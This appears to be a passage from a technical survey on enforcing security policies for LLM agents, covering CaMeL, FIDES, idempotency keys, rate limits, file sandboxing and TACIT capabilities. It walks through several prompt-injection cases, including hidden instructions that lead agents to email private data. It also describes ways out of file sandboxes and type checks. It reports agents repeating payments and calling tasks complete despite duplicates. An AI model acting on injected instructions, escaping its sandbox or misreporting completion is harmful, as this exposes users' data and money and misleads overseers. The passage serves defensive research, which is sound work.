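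CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can find this violation before the program runs. It translates the program into a graph of states and gives each value one of four levels of trust. From most to least trusted, these are fixed text in the program, the user's input, the output of untrusted tools, and the output of the quarantined model. A value derived from several others takes the lowest level among them. The policy is a formula in temporal logic, where AG means "in every state, on every path":

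```
AG ( call_send_direct_message  →  recipient_trusted )
```

| Program step | New value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Read the channel | `messages` | untrusted tool |
| Ask the quarantined model | `email` | quarantined model |
| Send the message | none | the recipient is `email`, so the formula is false |

The model checker, a program that searches all the states, returns this path as a counterexample, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. If the policy trusts the user's address book, the model could look Bob up there. But trusting the address book may be unsafe, because some mail programs add people to it automatically, and an attacker may only need to exchange a few messages with the user to be added.

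### How well CaMeL works

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the attacks with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the same tests and reports that CaMeL was also much more secure than defenses that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Those defenses still rely on the model to ignore the planted instructions.

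Peters-Gill and colleagues then found that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent gives instructions to another. In their experiment, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinator gets the data from a database agent, has its quarantined model summarize it, and inserts the summary into a request to a notification agent. The database contains an attacker's hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

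The coordinator, the database agent and the notification agent all ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The coordinator and the database agent treated the hidden instruction as data, and neither changed its program. The notification agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the whole request, including the attacker's text, and wrote a program with an extra email step.

The researchers had configured no recipient policies because they wanted to test the separation of control from data. An allowlist would have blocked the email, but a provenance rule inside the notification agent probably would not have, because the attacker's address arrived in what that agent treats as the user's request.

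Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what the agents can be asked to do, this weakness affects any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data. Protecting each agent separately still stops some attacks. One attack used public data to trick a database agent into reading a private database. CaMeL reduced the attack's success rate to zero, although the researchers ran only five trials.

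Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving agent's privileged model receives only the instruction, and the data keeps its tags. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure is weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who knows of the gap and targets it than against the attacks in the benchmark. The repair reduces the number of tasks the agents complete, though only modestly with the strongest models.

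### Who may end up with the data

Birch should not receive Acme's invoice, even if Birch's address is on the allowlist and came from the user. To enforce this, the checker has to track data through the program. Information-flow tracking does this by labeling each value and computing each new value's label from the labels of its inputs.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that works this way. Its label for confidentiality is the set of people who may read a value. When the program combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result:

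```
readers(Acme's invoice)   = {user, accountant, Acme}
readers(Birch's invoice)  = {user, accountant, Birch}
readers(summary of both)  = {user, accountant}
```

The agent may send this summary to the accountant but not to Birch, because Birch is not in the last set. If a message has several recipients, all of them must be in that set.

A separate label records integrity, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) defines in its simplest form as whether data is trusted or untrusted. A single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. FIDES can apply different requirements to different arguments of a call. For example, it can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient both come from trusted data, while allowing the message itself to contain text from a web search.

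Under a strict policy, a simple agent can't complete ordinary requests such as "read my top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack". Once the emails enter the model's context, every later decision counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks the Slack message. FIDES stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then request the Slack message without having read anything an attacker could have written.

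The confidentiality rule ensures that a message carries no data to people who may not read it, but it does not prevent an attacker from triggering the message. In AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every injection attack with its policies on, and none of the designs tested, including FIDES, was safe without them. With the policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. That enforcement blocks much of what the basic agent tries to do, and both models are now old.

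### Finding a forbidden path in a program

When the agent writes its whole program in advance, a verifier can look for forbidden flows without running it. Meijer gives a policy for the agent that summarizes a user's mail. It names a *source*, where protected data enters the program, and a *sink*, where it must not arrive:

```
source:     the result of fetch_mail
sink:       the body of send_email
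condition:  the address is outside the user's company
```

In the earlier example of a malicious tool description, the program with the added step looks like this:

```
emails = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize(emails)
send_email(to = outside_address, body = summary)
return summary
```

The verifier draws an arrow from each value to every value computed from it, and searches for a route from the source to the sink:

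```
fetch_mail  →  emails  →  summary  →  body of send_email
```

The route exists and the address is outside the company, so the verifier rejects the program before any mail is fetched. Without the `send_email` line, the route would not exist and the program would pass. Meijer suggests using existing tools to search for such routes, such as CodeQL, which finds patterns in source code.

The result depends on how completely the policy lists the sinks. If `send_email` also accepts a subject line or an attachment, the summary could leave through either one. An attacker who receives all mail for a domain could have the program put a secret in the recipient address and leave the body empty. The verifier also needs a description of what each tool reads and writes. If one step saves the summary to a file and another attaches that file to a message, the summary leaves in the attachment. Following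 data through arbitrary shell commands is much harder.

### Why tracking blocks harmless messages

A label records everything that could have influenced a value, which is often much more than what did. Language models make this problem worse. Suppose an agent reads the user's mail and then writes to Birch, "Could you confirm the amount on your invoice?" The question may reveal nothing about the mail, but the mail was in the model's context. FIDES therefore gives the question the combined label of everything the model was shown, and the confidentiality rule blocks it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too cautious. They point to work that identifies which messages affected an answer and regenerates it from those alone, so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

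Analyzing a program in advance adds another source of false alarms. Consider this program:

```
if is_external(address):
    body = "All invoices are paid."
else:
    body = summary
send_email(to = address, body = body)
```

No run sends the summary outside the company. But an analysis that ignores the condition rejects the program, because `summary` can flow into `body` and the address may be external. A verifier that tracks the condition, as in the proofs about spending, could accept it.

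Some facts are also unavailable before the run. For example, the description of a calendar event may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if somebody else did, and CaMeLoT cannot determine which is the case when it checks the plan. It therefore treats every such value as untrusted and leaves decisions about permitted readers to CaMeL, which can look up the event's invitees at the time of the tool call.

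Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans. Both systems blocked the plan in 17 tasks. In another 16, only one system completed the task, mostly because CaMeL blocked plans because of facts such as who could read a file at that moment. The researchers had switched off plan repair for this comparison, so an agent that could revise its plan might have completed some of the blocked tasks.

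FIDES can relax the rules in a controlled way. The program can ask the quarantined model a question that allows only "yes" or "no", such as whether an email disputes an invoice. The label then records that the answer contains at most one bit, and a policy may accept the answer where it would reject free text. But a loop that asks twenty such questions can pass on twenty bits, enough to pick out one of about a million possibilities, so the policy should also limit the number of questions.

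Tracking can also miss a leak. Suppose a program sends an outsider the fixed text "See you on Monday" only if the user's mail mentions a merger. The text does not derive from the mail, so tracking finds no route from source to sink. But an outsider who knows the program learns about the merger from whether the message arrives. FIDES does not prevent such leaks. Ruling them out would require non-interference, a property defined by comparing many runs, and Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for practical agents.

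### Hiding the data from the agent

If the agent only has to deliver a document, there is no need for it to read the document at all. The travel contract by Ciliberto and colleagues handles the passport this way. Its clause is an allowlist for a single document:

```
everyone to whom the passport has been disclosed  ∈  {consulate}
```

The agent can request `sendPassport` with an address, but the Airlock holds the passport file, and the agent's view of the state leaves out its contents. When a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere, as described earlier, the Airlock rejects the call because of this clause.

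The clause alone would not be enough if the agent could read the passport. The agent could type the passport number into a hotel's comment box or a web search, and a checker would have to recognize it there, perhaps with its digits reversed or written out as words. Because the contents never reach the agent, nothing it writes can be derived from them. They can leave only through the tools that can send the file, and each of these records the recipient. The restriction therefore holds even though the agent has read the attacker's instruction and tried to follow it. Hiding the contents does not work for mail the agent has to summarize or an invoice whose amount it has to check.

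Data that the agent reads may reach another party before any tool call. Most agents run on a model hosted by another company, and everything in the model's context goes to that company's servers. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this happens even if every tool call carries a valid proof, so the parties have to decide whether the model's provider is a permitted recipient. The same question applies to CaMeL's quarantined model, which has no tools but may still be run by another company.

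The provider must be in readers(v) for every value v that enters a prompt. A user who wants only her accountant to see the report can add the provider to the permitted readers. Otherwise, she must run the model on a machine she controls or in a confidential computing environment, where the hardware is designed to keep the machine's operator from reading the data.

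## Limits on repeated actions

"Pay each invoice once", "send at most five messages a day" and "do not retry after a refusal" are all stateful rules, so the checker has to compare each call with earlier ones. If i and j are calls in the trace, with i before j, the three limits are:

```
each invoice once:    if i and j are both payments, then not same(i, j)
five a day:           for every moment x, at most 5 messages i have
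                      x - 24 hours < time(i) <= x
no retry after "no":  if the refusal of i arrives before the agent
                      requests j, then not same(i, j)
```

All three are safety properties, but two of them depend on `same`, and the user's sentence doesn't define it.

### What counts as the same action

The simplest way to test whether an action repeats an earlier one is to compare their arguments. Two payments are the same if the payee, amount and invoice number all match. This test misses a duplicate payment if the payee sends a reminder that lists the same debt under a new invoice number. A test of purpose, which checks whether both payments settle the same debt, would catch the duplicate, but somebody has to record which debt each payment settles. The two tests differ more for messages, because an agent that rewords a reminder changes its arguments but not its purpose.

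A test of effect checks what an action changed. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" twice has the same result as setting it once, so the repetition is harmless. Such operations are called *idempotent*. Sending 70 euros is not idempotent, because repeating it sends another 70 euros.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats two calls as the same action if they have the same user, operation, complete arguments and target after software has put these into a standard form. The calls must also share the same user confirmation, so the user can still approve a second, identical payment on purpose. The standard form needs separate rules for each tool. On 324 pairs of calls with equivalent effects, these rules cut the share of missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%, and they didn't wrongly match any of 324 pairs with different effects.

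An invoice number is usually enough to identify an invoice, provided the checker takes it from a trusted record. The harder problem is that the checker may be unable to determine whether an earlier payment happened.

### After a timeout

The guarded invoice program calls `pay` once for each invoice. Suppose `pay` comes from a library that repeats a request if no reply arrives in time. The bank pays Birch, but its reply gets lost:

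| Event | `total` in the program | Money that has left the account |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays Acme 80 and replies | 80 | 80 |
| The bank pays Birch 70, and the reply gets lost | 80 | 150 |
| The library repeats the request, and the bank pays Birch again | 80 | 220 |
| The second reply arrives | 150 | 220 |
| The program skips Dahl | 150 | 220 |

The program's trace contains one payment to Birch, and the proof that `total` stays within 200 is still valid. The tool model was wrong because it treated each call as one payment.

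The library could follow either of two simple policies. *At-most-once delivery* sends each request only once, so Birch gets 70 euros or nothing. *At-least-once delivery* repeats the request until a reply arrives, so Birch gets 70 euros, 140 or more. The user wants exactly one payment, and the caller alone can't guarantee that.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the bank statement before retrying is not enough to prevent a double payment. After a timeout, the network may have lost the request, in which case the bank will never act on it, or the request may still be on its way. The statement looks the same in both cases until the request arrives. An agent that is certain to finish the job must eventually resend a lost request. Because it can't tell the two cases apart, it will also resend a delayed one, and if the original takes long enough to arrive, Birch is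 paid twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

Li tested nine models on six simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When the action had taken effect immediately and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate, at 25%. When the network delivered a single request twice, the agent had no error to react to, and 74% of runs had duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

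Writes that the agents could not look up produced fewer duplicates (13%) than writes they could look up (28% to 31%), because without a lookup the agents usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened. Every request in these tasks ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once, and duplicates became more common without that sentence.

### Idempotency keys

The usual remedy is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets the receiver recognize a repeated request. The payment company Stripe gives the most detailed rules, in Stripe's *Advanced error handling* and Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. For the Birch invoice, the steps are:

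1. The program creates a key for this payment and saves it on disk before sending anything. The key can be random, or the program can derive it from a fixed identifier such as the invoice number.
2. The program sends the payment request with the key.
3. The service has no record of the key, so it makes the payment and stores the result under that key.
4. The reply gets lost, and the program sends the same request with the same key.
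5. The service finds the key, confirms that payee and amount match the original, and returns the stored result without paying again. If the first request is still running, the service returns an error, and the program waits and tries again.

Idempotency keys expire after a period that varies by company. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API and allows 30 days in the second. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours, and Chargebee for 30 minutes, according to *Idempotent requests*. A program that repeats a request after 40 minutes is therefore safe with Stripe and Lead Bank but may charge the customer twice with Chargebee. If 24 hours pass without an answer, Stripe advises in its guide to look up what happened rather than retry with either the old key or a new one. A service can avoid the problem by never allowing a key to be reused for a different request, as *When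 AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes, but it must then keep every key forever.

A restart is more dangerous than expiry. If the program kept a random key only in memory, it generates a new one after restarting, and the service treats the repeated request as a new payment. Stripe's libraries can generate keys automatically, but a program that repeats a payment in a separate library call or after a restart must save the key and supply it itself. Keeping the key in the model's context is no safer, because compaction can remove it, as it removed Yue's instruction.

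The model may also change the key. When Li made every write in the simulated services accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 56 repeats whose first attempt had no key and two in which the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key next to an unrelated one. The model reused the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the other an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family always chose the correct key. Ordinary software should therefore attach the key and replace any key that the model supplies.

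How that software computes the key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives it from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the current time period. A retry in the next period gets a new key, and two identical payments that the user intends within one period share a key, so the second never happens. The paper's wrapper, which also checks for the effect before retrying, cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task at the highest fault level. This result comes from a simulation with one small model and only 25 runs per setting.

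### What the program and the service each owe

Let k(v) be the key for invoice v. The guarantee needs a promise from each side:

```
program:   every request to pay v carries k(v), with the same payee and amount
           different invoices have different keys
           no request with k(v) reaches the service after k(v) expires
service:   until k(v) expires, at most one request with k(v) causes a payment

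therefore  at most one payment leaves the account for v
```

Static verification can cover the program's first two lines. The third also depends on the network, because a request sent in time can arrive late. This is unlikely to matter if the window is a day, but it might if the window is 30 minutes. To guarantee exactly one payment rather than at most one, the program must also keep trying until the service answers, and the service must eventually do so.

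The service's line is an assumption about someone else's software, as is the service condition for spending caps. The draft internet standard for idempotency keys, IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), would require services to publish their rules on when keys expire. It also warns that a client can't assume a service will honour a key unless the client knows this beforehand.

Some services recognize repeats without a key. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a May 2026 incident in which an outside system triggered an agent, received an error although the agent had started work, and sent the same message again eight seconds later. The developers' fix compares the sender and exact bytes of each message with those of the last 30 seconds. This works when a machine resends an identical message, but a model that writes its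 request again will probably produce different bytes.

Even a perfect idempotency key doesn't show whether an action happened before a crash. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect. With keys and a saved record of each action, but no lookup at the receiving service, the restarted software repeated no actions, but in all 100 cases it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. Adding the lookup resolved all 100 cases. The full set of safeguards cut operations per second to about a seventh, in tests on single machines with 24 constructed cases.

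### Single-use permissions

Some programming languages can rule out repeated calls before the program runs. In a language with *affine types*, the program may use certain values at most once. Rust works this way by default: passing a value to a function usually gives it away, and the compiler rejects any later use. Suppose that `pay` demands a permit that names one invoice:

```
pay(birch_permit)
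pay(birch_permit)      // rejected: the first call has used up the permit
```

The compiler checks this on every path, including through loops, so no separate loop invariant is needed. For example, the guarded program could loop through a list of permits and pay with each one that fits under the cap. The stricter *linear types* require the program to use each value exactly once, so they would reject the guarded program, which leaves Dahl's permit unused. Affine types therefore suit an instruction that combines "once" with a cap.

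The guarantee holds only if the agent's program cannot create or copy permits and the trusted function that issues them issues only one per invoice number. Without the one-per-number rule, two saved copies of Birch's invoice would yield two permits. A permit also lasts only as long as the program runs. If the program crashes after paying Birch and restarts, it rereads the folder and receives a new permit for the same invoice.

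Agents that use single-use tokens at run time have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues exposed agents to lost replies, timeouts, ambiguous results and restarts in 10,152 runs. In 39.8% of them, the agent asked for an equivalent action again. A system that tracked only used tokens always rejected the old token but then issued a new one for the same approval.

CapLease limits repeated actions by storing each approval in a database with the number of uses allowed. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of a new allowance. Before each action, the system marks one use as taken and fixes the idempotency key, so a restart continues the same attempt. CapLease caused no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software, but duplicates reappeared with a receiver that ignored the key. An ordinary server database with the same records prevented duplicates equally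 well, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the form of the token.

### Proving a bound on the number of calls

A limit such as "at most five messages" requires counting. Suppose an agent writes a program that sends up to three reminders about each invoice:

```
for inv in invoices:
    tries = 0
    while tries < 3 and not answered(inv):
        send_reminder(inv)
        tries = tries + 1
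```

The verifier adds a counter, `sent`, that exists only for the proof. When the program has finished d invoices, the outer loop's invariant is sent ≤ 3d, and the inner loop's is sent ≤ 3d + tries, with tries ≤ 3. The program therefore sends at most 3n messages for n invoices.

*Resource-bound analysis* refers to methods that find such formulas automatically. One common approach allocates three units to each invoice and subtracts one unit for every message. If the total cannot fall below zero on any execution path, 3n is a valid bound on the number of messages sent for n invoices.

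With three invoices the bound is nine, so the verifier can't prove a limit of five. Most runs may send fewer because customers may answer the first reminder, but the proof has to cover the run in which nobody answers. Making `sent` an actual program variable and adding `sent < 5` to the inner condition keeps the program within the limit for a folder of any size.

The bound counts only the calls in the program's text. If the underlying library retries each failed request up to twice, as in an example in Stripe's guide, nine calls can become 27 requests. The extra requests are harmless if they carry idempotency keys. Otherwise each one may deliver another message, so the bound has to include retries.

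When there is no complete program to analyze, a gateway can enforce a limit by counting calls. *AgentCap* (2026) gives the agent a signed token with an expiry time and a call budget. The gateway checks the remaining budget before every call.

### Rate windows

"Five messages a day" adds a clock to the count. The easiest version resets the counter at midnight, and it has the same weakness as a spending cap per calendar month:

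| Time | Messages sent | Counter that resets at midnight | Sent in the last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 23:50 to 23:59 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tuesday 00:00 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tuesday 00:01 to 00:10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An agent limited to five messages per calendar day can send ten in 20 minutes, five just before midnight and five just after. Ten is also the most it can send in any 24 hours, since that period overlaps at most two calendar days. Issuing a new five-call token every morning has the same flaw, because the agent can use the old token just before it expires and the new one just after.

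The formula at the start of this section applies to every 24-hour period and rules this out. The checker only needs to store the times of the last five messages. It allows another message if there have been fewer than five, or if the oldest of those five is at least 24 hours old. The first new message on Tuesday could go out at 23:50.

Many services use a *token bucket* instead. Credits accumulate at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each message uses one. If the bucket holds five credits and gains one every 4.8 hours, an agent that starts with a full bucket can send five messages at once and four more before 24 hours have passed, exceeding a limit of five a day. Reducing the bucket's capacity to one credit enforces the limit, but forces the agent to wait 4.8 hours between messages.

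All of these rules limit when the agent can ask to send messages, so if a mail server holds Monday's five messages until Tuesday, the recipient may still get ten in one day.

### After a refusal

To verify that a program obeys "do not retry after a refusal", the checker has to tell refusals from other failures. A declined bank card is a refusal, while a "too many requests" error means the program may try again later. A general server error leaves the outcome unknown, because the service may have acted before it failed. In Li's tests, when a general server error hid a success, the strongest models repeated the action in 8% of runs and two weaker models did so in 47%.

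Stripe stores the results of requests, including many errors, under their idempotency keys, so repeating a declined request with the same key returns the same error. This gives an agent a reason to create a new key, which allows another attempt, so the rule has to compare invoices rather than keys.

An agent can also repeat a refused request in a different form. If the user refuses a payment of 40 euros to Crane, the agent might propose two payments of 20 euros. Recognizing these as the same request requires judging their purpose, which a monitor can't do reliably. It can instead enforce a broader rule, such as blocking all payments to Crane until the user allows them again, but this will delay some legitimate payments.

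Agents also do better when they learn the reason for a refusal. Xu and colleagues found that, of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 at first, 37 when the rejection came with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the stated reason to make a new plan.

### Undoing and holding back

*Compensation* means running a second action that offsets the first, such as refunding a duplicate payment. If Birch returns the extra 70 euros, the balance is right again, but spending has already gone over the cap. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate for the same reason. Compensation also depends on choosing the right offsetting action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, *SagaLLM* (2025), for leaving that choice to the language model, which may get it wrong.

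The alternative is to delay irreversible actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's calls into a transaction, a set of actions that take effect together or not at all. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but holds the email until the whole transaction succeeds. In the paper's tests, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

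On simulated retail tasks in which 30% of calls failed in some way, Atomix completed 57% without leftover or duplicate effects, while most of the alternatives managed 0% to 7%. Restoring a saved state and replaying the calls did almost as well, at 53%, on a sample of 30 tasks, but restoring a saved state can't unsend an email. Even if the system holds a payment at first, the reply can still be lost after it releases the payment. Atomix therefore attaches a key to every effect, and its developers don't claim that each effect will happen exactly once after a crash.

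## File-access bounds

"Read only /work/invoices, write only /work/report" is a limit on files, but an agent's call contains only a path, which is text. The operating system works out which file the path leads to, and the answer can change from one moment to the next. The contract therefore has to refer to the files themselves. For a call c, let reads(c) be the files and folders it reads, and changes(c) those it creates, alters or deletes. If inside(d) is everything in folder d and its subfolders at the moment of access, the limits are:

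```
reads(c)    ⊆  inside(/work/invoices)
changes(c)  ⊆  inside(/work/report)
```

Both limits apply to sets of files because one call can affect several files. For example, moving an invoice into the report folder also removes it from /work/invoices, which breaks the limit on changes. Taken literally, the limit on reading keeps the agent from rereading its own report. An agent that must read back every file it writes, as in the earlier Toolathlon rule, could then write nothing, so the user would have to make /work/report readable too.

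### Why comparing paths is not enough

The obvious check is whether a path begins with the text `/work/invoices`. All four of these paths pass:

| Path in the call | Where it leads |
|---|---|
| `/work/invoices/acme.pdf` | the Acme invoice |
| `/work/invoices-old/acme.pdf` | another folder, whose name begins the same way |
| `/work/invoices/../payroll.csv` | `/work/payroll.csv`, because ".." means "go up one folder" |
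| `/work/invoices/latest/acme.pdf` | anywhere, if `latest` is a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path |

Requiring a slash after `invoices` excludes similarly named folders. Removing ".." from the text of a path is less reliable. Suppose /work/invoices contains a link, `latest`, that points to /archive/2025. On Unix systems, `/work/invoices/latest/../acme.pdf` follows the link and then goes up one folder, to /archive/acme.pdf. A checker that cancels `latest` against ".." would wrongly treat the path as inside /work/invoices. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, notes that Windows does cancel the two, so the same check can be right on Windows and wrong on Unix.

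An attacker can plant a link without having an account on the user's computer. Neil points out that an archive can contain a link followed by a file whose path runs through that link. When a program unpacks the archive, it writes the file wherever the link points. The attacker could send the user an invoice in such an archive.

Both kinds of mistake have occurred in a file tool for agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, includes a reference file server that should open only files in folders the user has allowed. According to OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a software vulnerability database, older versions could give access to files outside an allowed folder if their paths began with the same text as the folder's path. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) reports that links inside an allowed folder could also lead out of it. The developers fixed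 the path comparison in version 0.6.3 and the links in version 0.6.4.

A proof about an agent's program would not have revealed either fault, because such a proof relies on a model of how the tools behave. The natural model of this server falsely assumes that it opens only files in the allowed folders.

### Paths that change after the check

A more careful checker first resolves the path, by following every link and every "..", and compares the result with the allowed folder. This can still fail if the tool afterwards opens the file by its name:

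| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The checker resolves `/work/report/paid.txt`, finds an ordinary file in the report folder, and allows the write |
| 2 | Another program replaces `paid.txt` with a link to `/work/payroll.csv` |
| 3 | The tool opens `/work/report/paid.txt`, follows the link, and overwrites the payroll file |

Programmers know this as a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The other program could be one that the agent itself started a moment earlier.

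The fix is to check and use the same object. The tool opens the allowed folder once and keeps a *handle*, a reference to the folder itself instead of its name. It then follows each requested path from that handle, one part at a time, and refuses any step that would leave the folder. The last step opens the file, and the tool reads or writes through that file's handle without using the path again. As Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains, the handle keeps referring to the same file whatever happens to the path. The tool therefore refuses to follow the link if it replaces `paid.txt` before the file is opened, and keeps using the original file if the link arrives later.

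The Go programming language has included this method as `os.Root` since version 1.24. It still allows links and ".." as long as they stay inside the folder. Neil notes that bind mounts, which make one folder appear inside another, can still lead outside the permitted folder, though creating them requires administrator rights. Neil also notes that the race remains when a Go program runs on a JavaScript platform, where it has no such handles. Go's documentation also describes a race on Unix when a program changes a file's permissions, owner or timestamps.

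Handles also can't help when one file has two names. A *hard link* gives a file a second name, possibly in another folder, and both names have equal status. If /work/report contains a hard link to the payroll file, which the user thought was safe in /work, a write through that link changes the payroll file but satisfies the formal limit, because the file is also in the report folder.

### Frame conditions

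A limit that allows changes only inside /work/report doesn't protect the files already in that folder. An agent could delete last year's reports from it without breaking the limit. To protect them, the contract needs a frame condition stating that those files stay unchanged.

Meijer's example of deleting foo.txt and bar.txt shows how to write one. The tool `delete_file` accepts a pattern, and the model writes the single call `delete_file("*.txt")`, which is shorter than two separate calls. If F is the set of files before the run and F' the set afterwards, the obvious postconditions are:

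```
delete_file(p):   every file that matches p is absent from F'
the program:      foo.txt ∉ F'  and  bar.txt ∉ F'
```

The program meets its postcondition, but it would also delete a file such as notes.txt. The frame conditions are:

```
delete_file(p):   a file that does not match p is in F' exactly if it was in F
the program:      a file other than foo.txt and bar.txt is in F'
                  exactly if it was in F
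```

Meijer states only the tool's condition, but the program needs one too. The program's condition excludes the `*.txt` version, because F could contain notes.txt, which would then be missing from F'.

The verifier can accept the correct program only because the tool's condition rules out deleting any other file. Without that condition, the verifier could prove that `delete_file("foo.txt")` removes foo.txt, but not that it leaves notes.txt in place. It would then reject even a program that deletes the two files one by one. Meijer traces this difficulty to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who described it in 1969 as the frame problem.

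These conditions cover only which files exist. A program that also emptied notes.txt would pass, because the file would still be there. The earlier incident in which Claude Code blanked a source file shows that this is a realistic risk. To protect the contents as well, the contract can require:

```
for every file f in F except foo.txt and bar.txt:   content'(f) = content(f)
```

In the invoice task, a similar condition could protect every file that existed before the run, so the agent could add a report but not overwrite an old one. A verifier would reject the guarded program because `paid.txt` may already exist from last month. To pass, the agent would have to choose a name that is certain to be new.

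A frame condition compares the state before and after a run, but the limit on changes applies to each call. A program that empties the payroll file and then restores it satisfies the frame condition but breaks the limit. Comparing two snapshots of the disk is also unreliable if the user saves a file of her own during the run, so the condition should cover only changes that the agent's calls make.

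### Folders as values in a program

Once a tool works with handles, a program doesn't need general access to files. It can receive one value that stands for the report folder and have no other way to reach a file. Such a value is a *capability* in the usual sense, unlike the tags in CaMeL. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system in which agents write programs in Scala 3 and the compiler tracks where each capability can go.

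In slightly simplified form, a TACIT program that writes the report looks like this:

```
requestFileSystem("/work/report"): fs =>
    fs.access("paid.txt").write("150")
```

The value `fs` stands for the folder and exists only inside the indented block. When the program calls `access`, TACIT's library checks that the path lies inside the folder and stops the program if it doesn't. The check happens at run time, so the library still has to handle links and race conditions, but it can do so in one place for every program.

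The compiler's task is to keep `fs` inside its block. Consider a program that tries to save the access for later:

```
later = requestFileSystem("/work/report"): fs =>
    () => fs.access("paid.txt").read()
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file only when called. The compiler gives this function the type `() ->{fs} String`, where the braces list the capabilities the function may use. `fs` doesn't exist outside the block, so no type there can refer to it, and the program doesn't compile. Hiding `fs` in a list or in an outside variable fails for the same reason. In one of the experiments, an agent tried to return a list of files from the block, and the compiler rejected the program because every item in the list carried `fs`.

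This gives each permission a definite end, so code the agent writes for one request in a long conversation can't keep its access to the folder during the next request.

TACIT's published library does not yet have a read-only file type, which the user's instruction "read only /work/invoices" would need. Any file obtained from `fs` can also be written, appended to and deleted. Adding a read-only type is straightforward because the library is meant to be extensible. Someone other than the agent must also choose the folders, since the agent's program could otherwise name the whole disk. Odersky and colleagues describe a short list of available capabilities that people review before the agent starts, and the folders could be chosen there.

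### The Classified wrapper and safe mode

A folder limit does not control what the agent does with a file it is allowed to read. Suppose /work/invoices also contains a confidential supplier contract. The agent should use it to check prices, but the company that hosts the agent's model should not receive the text. The user can mark the file's location as classified, and TACIT will then return the text inside a wrapper of type `Classified`.

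The program can work on the wrapped text only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function and wraps the result again. The function must be *pure*, meaning that it uses no capabilities and so has no side effects:

```
contract.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
contract.map(text => report.write(text))   // rejected: uses the capability report
contract.map(text => println(text))        // rejected: printing needs a capability
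```

If the program prints the wrapper, the agent receives only a row of asterisks, while the user's screen shows the contents. The program can also send the wrapped text to a trusted model on the user's computer, which returns a wrapped answer. The agent can thus have a contract summarized without reading the contract or the summary. This approach does at compile time much of what label tracking in CaMeL and FIDES does at run time.

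A pure function can still crash, and its error message could contain the secret. TACIT catches such errors and hides the message. It does not prevent leaks through timing, which can happen if a function runs longer when the contract contains a certain word.

All of this depends on the types listing every capability that a piece of code can use. Ordinary Scala has ways around this. A type cast, for example, instructs the compiler to treat a value as having a different type, so a function that writes a file could pass as pure. The agent's code therefore has to compile in *safe mode*, which forbids:

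- unchecked casts and pattern matches, and annotations that turn off such checks
- a module of deliberately unsafe operations on capabilities
- reflection, which lets a running program look up and call functions by name
- global objects and functions that are not themselves safe, such as the ordinary print functions

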